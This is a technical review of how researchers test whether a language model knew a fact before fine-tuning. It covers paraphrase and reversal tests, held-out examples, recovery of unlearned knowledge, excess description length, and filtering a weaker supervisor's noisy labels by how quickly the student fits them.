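Pre-memorization accuracy is unreliable when only one text is correct. If the answer is a single token with probability q and researchers sample at temperature 1, accuracy is q and perplexity is 1/q, so each determines the other. With a perplexity threshold of p = 1.5, masked accuracy is q until q reaches 0.67 and zero after that. A fact whose probability rises slowly will score just under 0.67, while one that jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 between checks will score 0.1. The measure would depend on how often researchers checked and would give higher scores to facts that the model fitted slowly.

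Training the model to answer in full sentences would not solve this, because every correct sentence would still have to contain the same name, however it was worded.

For facts, researchers can vary the test question instead. They should fine-tune on a single wording, because training on several wordings can make even a new fact usable, as it did for O'Neill and colleagues' invented facts. Asking every test question before training also helps, as does including invented facts in the same run. The share of invented facts that pass a test is an estimate of how often a new fact will pass it.

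Researchers can test for memorization by rewording the training question. After training a model on "Who founded Science of Mind?", they might ask "Which person started Science of Mind?" If the model fails on several natural rewordings, it has probably tied the answer to the training question's wording. Passing rules out this crude kind of memorization, but it doesn't show that the model knew the answer before training. In the experiments with commercial models described earlier, some models correctly answered almost all reworded questions about news that was new to them.

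**Reversed questions.** After fine-tuning a model on who founded a movement, researchers can ask it "What movement did Ernest Holmes found?" Fine-tuning on "A is B" generally fails to teach "B is A", so a correct answer suggests that the model already had the link in that direction. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the model didn't know the fact, since the pretraining text may also have stated it mostly in one direction. The test suits facts with one answer in each direction. "Who was born in Leeds?" has thousands of right answers, so researchers would have to offer a choice of names and allow for guessing.

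A test that few known facts pass can still be more useful than one that most of them pass, if invented facts rarely pass it. Suppose 80 percent of known facts and 50 percent of invented ones pass a paraphrase test, while 40 percent of known facts and 2 percent of invented ones pass a reversal test. If the model knew 8 percent of the facts before training, passing the paraphrase test raises the probability that it knew a given fact from 8 percent to only 12 percent, while passing the reversal test raises it to about 63 percent. Researchers can also ask the reversed question before training, when a right answer may reveal knowledge that the original question did not bring out.

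Another test is to ask a question that requires the model to use the trained fact. For example, a model trained to answer that Benedict is in Hubbard County could be asked which state Benedict is in. To get from the county to Minnesota, it has to combine the trained answer with something else it knows. If it gives the right state and did not do so before training, the trained answer is more than an isolated string. The model may still have learned the fact during fine-tuning, since models can learn to use new facts. If it gives the wrong state but knows which state Hubbard County is in, the trained answer is probably not connected to the rest of its knowledge.

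This test may become more important as models grow. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) studied how models extend a newly learned property from one category to related ones, such as from robins to other birds. With continued pretraining on a fixed amount of data, larger Pythia models memorized faster but were slower to extend the property correctly. Early in training, a large model could therefore have fitted a fact but not yet be able to use it.

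Researchers can train the model further on unrelated questions and then ask the original ones again, but this doesn't reliably separate facts learned in pretraining from recently memorized ones. Nguyen and colleagues' models lost their first set of random strings after training on a second. However, Tirumala and colleagues found that the amount a model remembers of a memorized text eventually levels off, and at a higher level in larger models, so new facts can last too. Facts from pretraining can also be easily lost, especially MaybeKnown ones.

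In Kaplan and colleagues' theory, an answer's margin over its strongest rival protects it from being forgotten in later training, whether that margin came from pretraining or fine-tuning. Keeping or losing a fact is therefore weak evidence of when the model learned it. A better test would compare Known and invented facts that have equal margins when fine-tuning ends and similar overlap with the later training data. If the Known facts still lasted longer, something besides the margin must be protecting them, such as links to other things the model knows.

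## Checking with examples kept out of training

A model can't memorize an answer that never appears in its fine-tuning data. If it starts to answer a held-out question correctly during fine-tuning, it must have known the answer already, worked it out from the training examples, or guessed. Held-out questions are therefore a useful check on fitting speed.

### Facts that become correct without training

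Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi ran this check on the Gene Ontology, which gives code numbers to terms such as "nucleus" (GO:0005634). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 400 terms and withheld another 400. The model already knew 21 of the withheld terms, so they tested the other 379 after each of 20 epochs. They counted a term as correct the first time the model gave its code.

Only 22 of the 379 held-out terms (5.8 percent) became correct. About half of these did so by epoch 3, around when the model fitted the phenotype terms in the training set that it had latent knowledge of. Held-out terms that the model had latent knowledge of became correct at 13.67 times the rate of the others, after adjusting for how common the terms and codes are. Terms whose codes appear often in medical articles also became correct at a higher rate (hazard ratio 3.39).

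These ratios rest on very few cases. By a common rule of thumb, a Cox model needs about ten events per predictor, and this one had 22 events for four predictors. The ratio for latent knowledge is 13.67, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.39 to 42.59. If the ratio held throughout and nothing else mattered, about 13 of the 22 terms would have come from the 40 with latent knowledge and 9 from the 338 without it. The low end of the interval would give about 7 with latent knowledge and 15 without, and the high end about 17 and 5. The researchers describe the gains among terms without latent knowledge as negligible, which favours the high end.

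Some of the 22 may be correct by chance, because each term was checked 20 times and one right answer was enough. The ontology has 39,354 terms, so guessing uniformly for 338 terms at each of 20 checks would produce only about 0.2 hits. But a model is likely to give codes it has seen often. If it chose evenly among 1,000 common codes that included all the right answers, it would be expected to produce almost 7 hits. The true figure would be lower, because a model often repeats its answer from one epoch to the next. Researchers could estimate it by marking the model's answers against a shuffled answer key, which preserves how often the model gives each code but removes the link between codes and terms.

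The model also started to get wrong some withheld terms that it had known at the start. The losses described earlier suggest that this happened to about 19 of the 21 at some point. The number of withheld terms that the model got right at any one time may therefore have hardly changed. Perhaps fine-tuning only reordered answers that were already close to the top, moving some right ones into first place and others out of it. Even then, the answers that moved up did not come from the fine-tuning data, but it would be hard to argue that training had drawn them out.

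The model could also have inferred some codes, because related terms can have neighbouring codes. For example, "nuclear envelope" is GO:0005635, and "nucleus" is GO:0005634. Held-out facts are a reliable test only if the training facts don't help the model guess them.

The check also misses many facts that the model partly knew. By the estimate above, only about a third of the withheld terms with latent knowledge ever became correct, whereas the model fitted nearly all the phenotype terms with latent knowledge when it trained on them.

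Researchers could use held-out facts to test fitting speed directly. They would first fine-tune a model on all their Unknown facts and some Known ones, recording how early it fitted each. They would then fine-tune the original model on a random half of the Unknown facts, test it on the other half, and repeat the process from the original model with the halves swapped. Every Unknown fact would then have both a fitting speed and a result from a run that never trained on it. Suppose the model had fitted 100 of the Unknown facts early and 900 late. If it answered 12 percent of the early group correctly when they were held out, compared with 2 percent of the late group, fitting speed would have detected knowledge that sampling missed.

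### Knowledge that someone has suppressed

Models recover held-out facts much more readily when a single cause has been hiding all of them. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) examined whether unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge, removes facts or only makes them harder to bring out. They count a fact as removed only if the final weights carry no information about it. For example, the weights should give no clue whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

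Their method starts with facts that are almost impossible to guess from one another. They split these at random into two sets, T and V, and apply unlearning to both. Then they retrain the model on T and test it on V. Training on T can't teach the facts in V, so if the model gets V right, those facts must have survived in the weights. The measure is

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T)

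Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. They applied unlearning to plain statements of the facts, then retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that a change of format alone would not protect the model. Three of their datasets covered things the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from many subjects, and questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They tried three unlearning methods, at strengths that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5 percent. The recovery rate was at least 88 percent in every case.

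The 88 percent recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived because it includes correct guesses, but most of the knowledge did survive. If the original model scored 60 percent on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of 52.8 percent. Guessing alone gives 25 percent, so the model would have recovered 27.8 of the 35 points above chance, or 79 percent.

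The fourth dataset gave a different result. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on the birth years of invented people, then applied unlearning. The recovery rate was high for one unlearning method but below 35 percent for the other two. As a control, they retrained a model that had never learned the birth years, and its best accuracy on V was 31.2 percent. If the original model scored about 98 percent, as it did in a related experiment, complete removal would give a recovery rate of about 32 percent. The two methods with low recovery rates may therefore have removed nearly all of the information.

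Deeb and Roger suspect that a model learns facts more superficially from fine-tuning than from pretraining. The small-model experiments in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* fit this view. Fine-tuning almost stopped a model from writing stories with a twist, but reversing the fine-tuning easily restored the ability. If Deeb and Roger are right, facts that researchers plant by fine-tuning are an imperfect substitute for facts from pretraining.

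The check can easily go wrong, as it did in an earlier version of the birthday experiment, where a few of the invented names appeared more than once with different birthdays. Retraining on T seemed to bring back the unlearned facts. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods. Duplicate names therefore matter both within the training set and between it and the held-out set.

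Deeb and Roger also tried hiding facts in a way that left little doubt the model still held them. They taught a model the invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98 percent. Then they froze those layers and trained the second half to give wrong answers about some people and right answers about others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35 percent. After retraining on some of the hidden birthdays, the model scored 83 percent on the rest.

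A failure to recover V would be weaker evidence, because if a model stored each fact in a separate part of its weights, retraining on T might do nothing for V. Such separation probably explains much of the difference between a recovery rate of 88 percent here and 5.8 percent in the Gene Ontology. Unlearning suppresses many facts at once, so undoing it for some facts tends to undo it for others. A fact that appeared only twice in pretraining is hard for the model to produce because its trace is weak, and training on other facts won't necessarily strengthen it.

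### Faster relearning

Deeb and Roger chose this method over the simpler one of training the model on the unlearned facts themselves and counting the updates it needs to relearn them. Their main objection is that the count has no reliable baseline. If a model relearns a fact in fifty updates, we can't tell from that number alone whether the fact was hidden or removed. They add that some unlearning methods deliberately slow down later fine-tuning. Both objections also apply to using fitting speed as a test of what a model already knew.

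A control model that never had the knowledge can supply the baseline. Hermann Ebbinghaus used a similar comparison in his nineteenth-century studies of human memory. He found that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, and the effect is known as savings:

savings = 1 − (steps to relearn) / (steps for a learner without the earlier experience)

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, measured savings in speech recognition models. They were inspired by people adopted abroad as young children, who lose their first language but later pick up its sounds more quickly. The researchers trained models on one language (German in the main example), switched abruptly to another (French), and then trained them on the first again.

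After 4,000 updates on French, the model seemed to have forgotten German. It predicted the next piece of a German transcript correctly 25.9 percent of the time, and 25.4 percent when the researchers scrambled its representation of the audio, so it was hardly using the sound. Yet it later relearned German to 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than a model that had only learned French, and 12.8 percent fewer than a model that had started with English and switched to French. These figures imply that an early start in English reduced the number of steps by less than 2 percent, so nearly all of the advantage came from the earlier German training.

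This is good evidence that training can leave traces which speed up later learning even when performance has fallen to chance. It is less encouraging for the fitting-speed test, because the saving was small and the researchers could detect it only by comparing averages over several training runs. If new facts take from 5 to 20 epochs to fit, nobody could detect a 14 percent saving on a single fact.

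Plantinga and colleagues exchanged groups of layers between models and found that the advantage shrank most when they replaced the earliest layers, which process sound before the model identifies speech sounds such as vowels. The model had kept an improved ability to process German sounds, not the lost knowledge of German words. Similarly, a language model might fit a fact early because pretraining gave it good representations of similar names, even if pretraining never taught it that fact.

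The training text also affects how quickly old knowledge returns. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which harmless fine-tuning brings back facts that a model had unlearned. Earlier work with the BLUR benchmark had concluded that text on the same topic as the unlearned facts is the most effective, but it compared training sets of different sizes after one epoch, so the larger sets got more updates. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of updates and recorded the best result along the way, most of the advantage disappeared. In a test about Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as passages about the character.

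Their main experiment used a Llama 2 model that had learned about 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of them. The test was whether the model would again name an author from a description, such as one born in Kuwait City on a given date. One retraining set asked other questions about the same ten authors. The other asked for the names of different authors in the same sentence form. To measure how alike two sentences are, the researchers used

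similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one)

where an edit adds, removes or changes one character. The set with the same sentence form had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the set on the same authors. It brought back more of the names under all three unlearning methods. In one setting, the questions about the same authors recovered nothing however long the training ran, while the questions in the same form worked within a few updates. This is striking because the unsuccessful set contained the authors' names.

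Yoon and colleagues explain this by splitting each answer into its standard wording ("The full name of the author is …") and the name itself. Unlearning had raised the loss on the wording more than on the name. Retraining on the same form restored the wording, and then the name as well. When they unlearned from varied paraphrases of the questions instead, the two losses rose about equally, and after 50 unlearning steps retraining did not restore the names.

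The two retraining sets differed in form, but also in that only one of them asked for names. Practice at giving names may have mattered as much as the wording of the sentence. Either way, the result makes it harder to infer from speed what the model already knew. A model may relearn a full sentence quickly because it is recovering a familiar phrase, which is another reason to score only the name. A held-out fact may also stay wrong only because the training questions had a different form, so the training and held-out questions should have the same form.

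The logic of held-out tests still holds despite this finding. The questions in the same form never included the names the model produced, so it must have stored those names in its weights, even though sentence form affected whether it produced them.

### Counting the information absorbed

Held-out examples can also help to measure how much a model learned from a whole dataset. Donoway and colleagues propose a quantity called excess description length, or EDL. It combines the first-pass losses with the loss on held-out examples at the end:

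EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L(test)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it first trains on that example, n is the number of examples, and L(test) is the final model's average loss on held-out examples of the same kind. If the losses use base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits.

The formula comes from a problem in communication. Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of n questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time, using a code that gives shorter messages to answers with higher probability under the model. After each answer, both train their copies on it. An answer with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is also the model's loss, so the total length of the transmission is the sum of the first-pass losses. If each new answer takes L(test) bits after training, n new answers would take n × L(test) bits. Subtracting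 this from the total gives the part of the message that improved the model's predictions about new questions.

Suppose there are 100 training examples, each with four equally likely answers. A model with no information about the task needs log₂ 4 = 2 bits per example.

| What happens | First-pass losses | 100 × final test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss drops from 2 to 0.2 after five examples | 5 × 2 + 95 × 0.2 = 29 | 20 | 9 bits |
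| Loss falls steadily from 2 to 0.2 | 100 × 1.1 = 110 | 20 | 90 bits |
| The answers are random | 200 | 200 | 0 bits |
| The answers are random, and memorizing them makes the model overconfident | 200 | 262 | −62 bits |

The models in the top two rows end up equally good, but one absorbed ten times as much information during training, so its record looks like new learning while the other's looks like elicitation. In the bottom row, the model has trained for many epochs and gives 70 percent to one option and 10 percent to each of the others on every new question. Because the answers are random, its average test loss is 2.62 bits, worse than the 2 bits it would get by giving all four options equal probability. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is not negative on average if no update raises the expected loss on new examples, but prolonged memorization violates that condition.

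A single example can be enough for elicitation if it shows the model which of its existing skills to use. The paper gives the example of "What is 2 + 2?", where "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable replies. One solved example shows which kind of reply the user wants. If four kinds of reply were equally likely and the model answered everything perfectly after that example, EDL would be 2 bits no matter how many more examples followed.

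Donoway and colleagues go further and argue that one label can resolve many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the data, even when the label has little entropy. This can be true of a particular label value, but not of the average over possible values. Suppose there are eight equally likely rules, and only one predicts "yes" for a certain question. A "yes" then identifies the rule and provides 3 bits, but it occurs only one time in eight. On average the label provides 0.54 bits, which equals its entropy.

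Learning something new can produce a different pattern as the dataset grows. Suppose a task involves K separate concepts, and the model's loss on a concept falls by Δ bits once it has trained on one example of it. Donoway and colleagues show that the average EDL per example is about

EDL / n = Δ × (K/n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

With 50 concepts and Δ = 2, this gives an EDL of about 0.18 bits per example for 10 examples, 0.60 for 90, and 0.20 for 500. EDL per example rises at first because each additional example helps to cover the task, then falls because later examples mostly repeat what the model has learned. In elicitation, it should fall from the start.

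*Bits That Count* applied EDL to several families of models, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. It reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. Donoway and colleagues give more detail on their companion experiments, which used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a 1-billion-parameter model trained on simple stories. EDL per token fell steadily with dataset size in elicitation and rose at first in teaching. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL per token dropped almost to zero.

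The most convincing of these experiments changed what a model knew before the measurement. The researchers first taught the model a skill such as multiplication in a different notation, then measured EDL on the target task. The information the model needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation. Since the target task stayed the same, its difficulty can't explain the change. Comparisons between Known and Unknown facts usually lack this control, because the two groups contain different facts.

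Elicitation and teaching also differed in how small an adapter could be. Performance fell well below that of full fine-tuning when EDL exceeded about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter in elicitation, compared with more than 1 bit in teaching. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* also found that training a few thousand to tens of thousands of parameters could recover 95 percent of the gain from full fine-tuning.

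EDL has some of the same weaknesses as fitting speed. If a lower learning rate delayed the drop in loss from five examples to 50, the elicitation case in the table would give 50 × 2 + 50 × 0.2 − 20 = 90 bits, the same as steady learning. EDL also depends on batch size. If all 100 examples were in one batch, the loss on each would be measured before any training, and EDL would be 200 − 20 = 180 bits in both cases. Donoway and colleagues accept that EDL depends on the training method and recommend keeping the method fixed in comparisons.

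A small EDL is also hard to measure because the formula multiplies any error in the test loss by n. If losses on single test questions have a standard deviation of 0.8 bits, an average over 100 questions has a standard error of 0.08 bits. With n = 100, that becomes 8 bits in the EDL, nearly as large as the 9 bits in the elicitation case. With 10,000 test questions, the error in the EDL would be 0.8 bits.

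For separate facts, a low EDL can mean either that the model already knew them or that they were new to it. Suppose a model trains on the birthplaces of 100 people it has never encountered. Once it has learned the format and the most common towns, knowing one person's birthplace doesn't help it predict another's. If the average loss on each training example just before the model first trains on it is, say, 8 bits, and the loss on held-out people is still 8 bits at the end, EDL is zero, as with random labels, even if the model later fits every example. A set of well-known facts could also give an EDL of only a few bits, because a handful of examples teaches the model how to respond. The loss on held-out questions distinguishes the two cases, because it falls sharply for the known facts and hardly at all for the new ones.

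### From a group to a single example

All of these checks work best for skills. If a model trained on 17 × 24 can also solve 36 × 12, it has not merely memorized the training example, and researchers can test it on any number of similar problems. They cannot test for an isolated fact this way, because whether a model knows where one person was born reveals little about whether it knew where another was.

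A training run can't both fit a fact and hold it out. If the model gets the fact right in a separate run that left it out, that is strong evidence of earlier knowledge, provided the answer is hard to guess. But most facts will stay wrong when held out, and for these facts, researchers have only group results. In the invented experiment with 100 early and 900 late facts, 12 percent of the early group became correct when held out. If the check detects about a third of partly known facts, as it may have done in the Gene Ontology, then roughly 36 percent of the early group were partly known. An early fact that stayed wrong when held out would have about a 27 percent chance of being partly known, and the check could not show which of these facts were.

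The first epoch comes closer to testing a single example, because each example is held out until the model first trains on it. Suppose the original model had a loss of 13 bits on a fact, and the loss had fallen to 9 when the fact first came up, halfway through the epoch. Training on other examples must have caused the fall. If the loss on similar facts had fallen only to 12 by then, the extra 3 bits might come from knowledge that the training was bringing out, or from a common answer or a clue in the name. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know how often each produces such a fall in facts of the same type, which they can learn only from other examples.

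## Using fitting speed when the labels are imperfect

When a developer fine-tunes a strong model on labels from a weaker one, some of the labels may be wrong. If the strong model already knows many of the true answers, it may fit the correct labels early and the wrong ones late, so fitting speed could help the developer find the errors.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up the standard experiment at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for half of a dataset and used it to label the other half. Then they fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those weak labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels, and its accuracy served as a ceiling. Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the student got from the supervisor's accuracy towards the ceiling:

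PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

With accuracies of 60 percent for the supervisor, 70 for the student and 80 for the ceiling, PGR is 50 percent.

Students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40 percent of the gap when they were close in size to their supervisors, but they recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors. Students usually recovered about 10 percent when the task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred.

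The students also learned some of their supervisors' errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its test accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. Stopping at the best point raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference task. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping when the student best matched weak labels on a validation set. If the performance gap is 20 accuracy points, a 10-point gain in PGR equals 2 points of accuracy. Finding the best point also requires correct labels, which is why Burns and colleagues call this "cheating".

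"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer on test questions. A perfect student would agree with a 70-percent-accurate supervisor 70 percent of the time, so any agreement above that must include copied errors. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Larger students copied fewer errors, although they had more capacity to fit them. Adding a loss term that reinforced the student's confident answers, even when they contradicted the label, reduced copying further. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the median PGR from about 25 to nearly 80 percent.

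These results are consistent with the hypothesis that a student first fits the labels that match its own knowledge and only later fits the supervisor's errors. They don't show that the student fits individual labels in that order. Accuracy fell before the student had trained on any example twice, so the student must have learned a general tendency to err as the supervisor did. To test the hypothesis directly, researchers would need to record whether each label is right, whether the student already knew the answer, and when the student fitted the label. No study of weak-to-strong training in language models seems to have reported all three.

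### Networks often fit correct labels first

Research on noisy labels provides more direct evidence. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, gave random labels to between 20 and 80 percent of the images in a training set. The networks reached their best accuracy on new images before they had fitted most of the training labels, and that accuracy fell as they fitted the random ones. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, randomly changed 40 percent of the labels in CIFAR-10. Early in training, their network gave the true category for many of the mislabelled images, but it eventually memorized the wrong labels.

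The later stage can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019), a model trained on CIFAR-10 with 50 percent label noise peaked at 84.8 percent accuracy and fell to 55.9 percent by the end of training.

Liu and colleagues prove that even a simple linear classifier can go through both stages. As in the head-start formula, each example's push is proportional to the probability the model has not yet put on its label. Suppose 70 examples have the right label, 30 have the wrong one, and all share one useful feature. When the model gives the true category a probability of 0.5, the right labels exert a total push of 35 and the wrong ones 15, so the model learns the true pattern. When that probability reaches 0.7, the two sides balance at 21 each. The model can then lower its loss further only by using details specific to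 individual examples, which is how it memorizes the wrong labels.

Small language models can behave the same way. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on four-digit addition, with wrong answers for 5 percent of the 40,000 training problems. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled problems, although it had never trained on their correct answers. It began to memorize the wrong answers only after step 5,000.

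Models don't always fit right labels before wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that arithmetic models fitted the wrong labels first when every update used the whole training set. Its explanation is that a wrongly labelled example can contribute more to an update than a correctly labelled one.

Unlike a pretrained student, these networks started with random weights, so they could not have known any answers. They fitted the correct labels early because those labels followed a pattern that they could learn from other examples. A student might likewise fit correct labels early because it is learning the task from its supervisor. Isolated facts offer no such pattern, so a correct label should have little advantage over a wrong one unless the student already knows something about the answer.

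### Splitting a dataset by its losses

Small-loss selection keeps the examples with the lowest losses early in training and treats the rest as possibly mislabelled. One version, Co-teaching, trains two networks, each on the examples that have a small loss for the other. Liu and colleagues point out that small-loss selection favours easy examples, which a model learns from slowly and which may not be varied enough.

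Arazo and colleagues replace a fixed cut-off with a mixture model. They divide all the losses by the largest one, so that each lies between 0 and 1, and assume that the losses come from two overlapping groups:

p(ℓ) = λ₁ f₁(ℓ) + λ₂ f₂(ℓ)

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the groups' shares of the data, and f₁ and f₂ are beta distributions. A beta distribution is proportional to ℓ^(α−1) (1 − ℓ)^(β−1), where α and β set its shape. It suits losses because it can be lopsided, with most values close to zero.

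The fitting procedure starts from a guess about the two groups and repeats two steps:

1. Calculate the probability that each example belongs to each group. For group 1 it is λ₁ f₁(ℓ) / p(ℓ).
2. Using those probabilities as weights, recalculate each group's share, mean and variance, and from these its α and β.

Arazo and colleagues stop after at most ten rounds. Suppose the low-loss group then has 70 percent of the examples (α = 2, β = 8) and the high-loss group has 30 percent (α = 6, β = 4). An example with a loss of 0.2 has a 99 percent chance of belonging to the low-loss group. The chance is 63 percent at a loss of 0.4 and 6 percent at 0.6.

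*Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling* (2021) applies the same mixture to text after a few warm-up epochs. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), small-loss selection is still a common way to handle noisy human preference data, but such methods often lack theoretical guarantees.

The calculation doesn't connect a high loss with a wrong label. On factual questions, the two groups could just as well be facts the student had already learned and facts it hadn't.

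### When a supervisor's errors come late

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a student model can fit its supervisor's wrong labels last. The data contain easy features, which the supervisor can use, and hard ones, which it can't. When an example has both, the supervisor labels it correctly from the easy feature, and the student learns the hard feature from such examples. With enough data, at some point in training the student has fitted every right label and no wrong one.

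In the simulation, the supervisor was 85 percent accurate. With 20,000 weak labels, the student became almost perfect on test examples, then got worse with further training. With 2,000 labels, its training accuracy rose before its test accuracy, but it still beat the supervisor after fitting every label, including the errors. With 75 labels, it also fitted every label but did only about as well as the supervisor. A student can therefore improve on its supervisor even if it doesn't fit the errors late. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise studies linear students that train to convergence.

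The student in Oh and colleagues' theory also starts from random weights, so everything it knows about the task comes from the fine-tuning data. It still fits the correct labels early. In this theory, then, early fitting helps identify correct labels but isn't evidence that the model knew the task before fine-tuning.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse a simpler student that learns each component of the supervisor's output at its own rate, ψ. After time t, it has copied a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of that component. If the true pattern has ψ = 1 and the errors have ψ = 0.01, then at t = 5 the student has copied 99 percent of the pattern and 5 percent of the errors. If it trains forever, it reproduces the supervisor's output exactly, including the errors. The student would copy an error that lies along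 a fast component as quickly as the truth. The best stopping time depends on the target, and different parts of a target may need incompatible stopping times.

Burns and colleagues found that the kind of error matters a lot. They made several sets of labels with the same number of errors in different places. Students learned errors on the longest questions much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors. When the errors were placed at random, accuracy often improved throughout training. When the researchers added the supervisor's opinion to each question, making it trivial to imitate, the average PGR fell from around 20 percent to 0.2 percent. They warn that future models may be very good at predicting what people would say, so human errors could be easy to imitate too. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proposes choosing supervisors by what the student inherits from them.

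This may also explain why findings about LoRA disagree. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites earlier work in which LoRA and similar methods handled label noise better than full fine-tuning, supposedly because they can memorize less. Burns and colleagues, however, found no benefit from LoRA at any rank they tried. Limited capacity should make unrelated errors harder to memorize, but errors that follow a simple rule take very little capacity to learn.

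### Recent work on language models

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of pretraining checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo models. Students outperformed their supervisors only when they started from later checkpoints. This supports the idea that weak labels mainly elicit what a student learned in pretraining. Their theory also predicts that a student improves early and then reaches a limit that depends on the supervisor's bias. They acknowledge that students without pretraining can surpass a supervisor in some settings, as Oh and colleagues' student does.

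Two papers agree that long training on weak labels is risky. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses error bounds and experiments with language models to argue against excessive training. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found significant overfitting to wrong labels on maths problems. It also found that simply removing wrong labels can leave a poorer set of questions, and the student then does badly on hard ones.

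A filter based on fitting speed would have to compete with methods that choose labels without measuring it. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a classifier to judge whether the strong model already knows an answer, and uses weak labels only where it doesn't. *Trust Functions* (2026) predicts from the supervisor's internal states whether each label is right. On tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained on labels filtered this way matched and sometimes beat students trained on correct ones.

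### Four kinds of label

A weak label can be right or wrong, and the student may or may not know the true answer. The wrong labels in this table are invented:

| Kind of label | Example | Student before training | Expected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, known | Science of Mind's founder: Ernest Holmes | Gives the same answer | Early |
| Right, unknown | Benedict's location: Hubbard County | Has no settled answer | Late |
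| Wrong, against knowledge | Barack Obama's birthplace: London | Answers Honolulu | Usually late |
| Wrong, unknown | Benedict's location: Cass County | Has no settled answer | Late |

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 questions and the student fits them as follows:

| Kind of label | Total | Fitted early | Fitted late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, known | 600 | 540 | 60 |
| Right, unknown | 150 | 15 | 135 |
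| Wrong, against knowledge | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Wrong, unknown | 150 | 15 | 135 |

Keeping only the early labels raises label accuracy from 75 to 97 percent, but nearly all of the correct labels that remain are ones the student already knew. The filter discards 135 of the 150 correct labels that could have taught the student something. A late fit is also poor evidence of an error, since 46 percent of the late labels are correct.

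Now suppose the supervisor names a country's largest city whenever a question asks for its capital, and this accounts for 80 of the 100 labels that contradict the student's knowledge. The student soon learns the rule and fits 72 of those 80 labels early. Accuracy among the labels fitted early falls to 86 percent, and the student may also apply the rule to new questions.

Yes-or-no labels cause a further problem. A student that guesses on questions it can't answer will agree with about half of the labels by chance, whether those labels are right or wrong, so it will seem to have fitted that half from the start.

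Asking the student before training can resolve most of the confusion. If it consistently answers Honolulu, the label "London" contradicts something it believes. If its answers about Benedict are scattered, it probably doesn't know the location. Asking first also exposes a systematic labeling error that the student would fit early in training. However, a student can be confidently wrong, and only an outside source can distinguish a correct label that contradicts a misconception from a wrong label that contradicts knowledge.

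Hubbard County and Cass County are harder to tell apart, because the student has no information that favours either. Researchers need other evidence, such as a reference work, the supervisor's internal states or a second supervisor. Suppose two supervisors are each right about half of such facts, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over 100 wrong answers. When they agree, they are right 99 percent of the time. On yes-or-no questions where each is 70 percent accurate, they are right only 84 percent of the time when they agree. Agreement is even weaker evidence if they learned the same mistakes from similar data.

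The supervisor's confidence is easier to use as a guide, but it may not help much. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5 to 20 percent of labels in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This improved the student when the labels were about 60 percent accurate, but stopped helping when accuracy reached around 70 to 80 percent.

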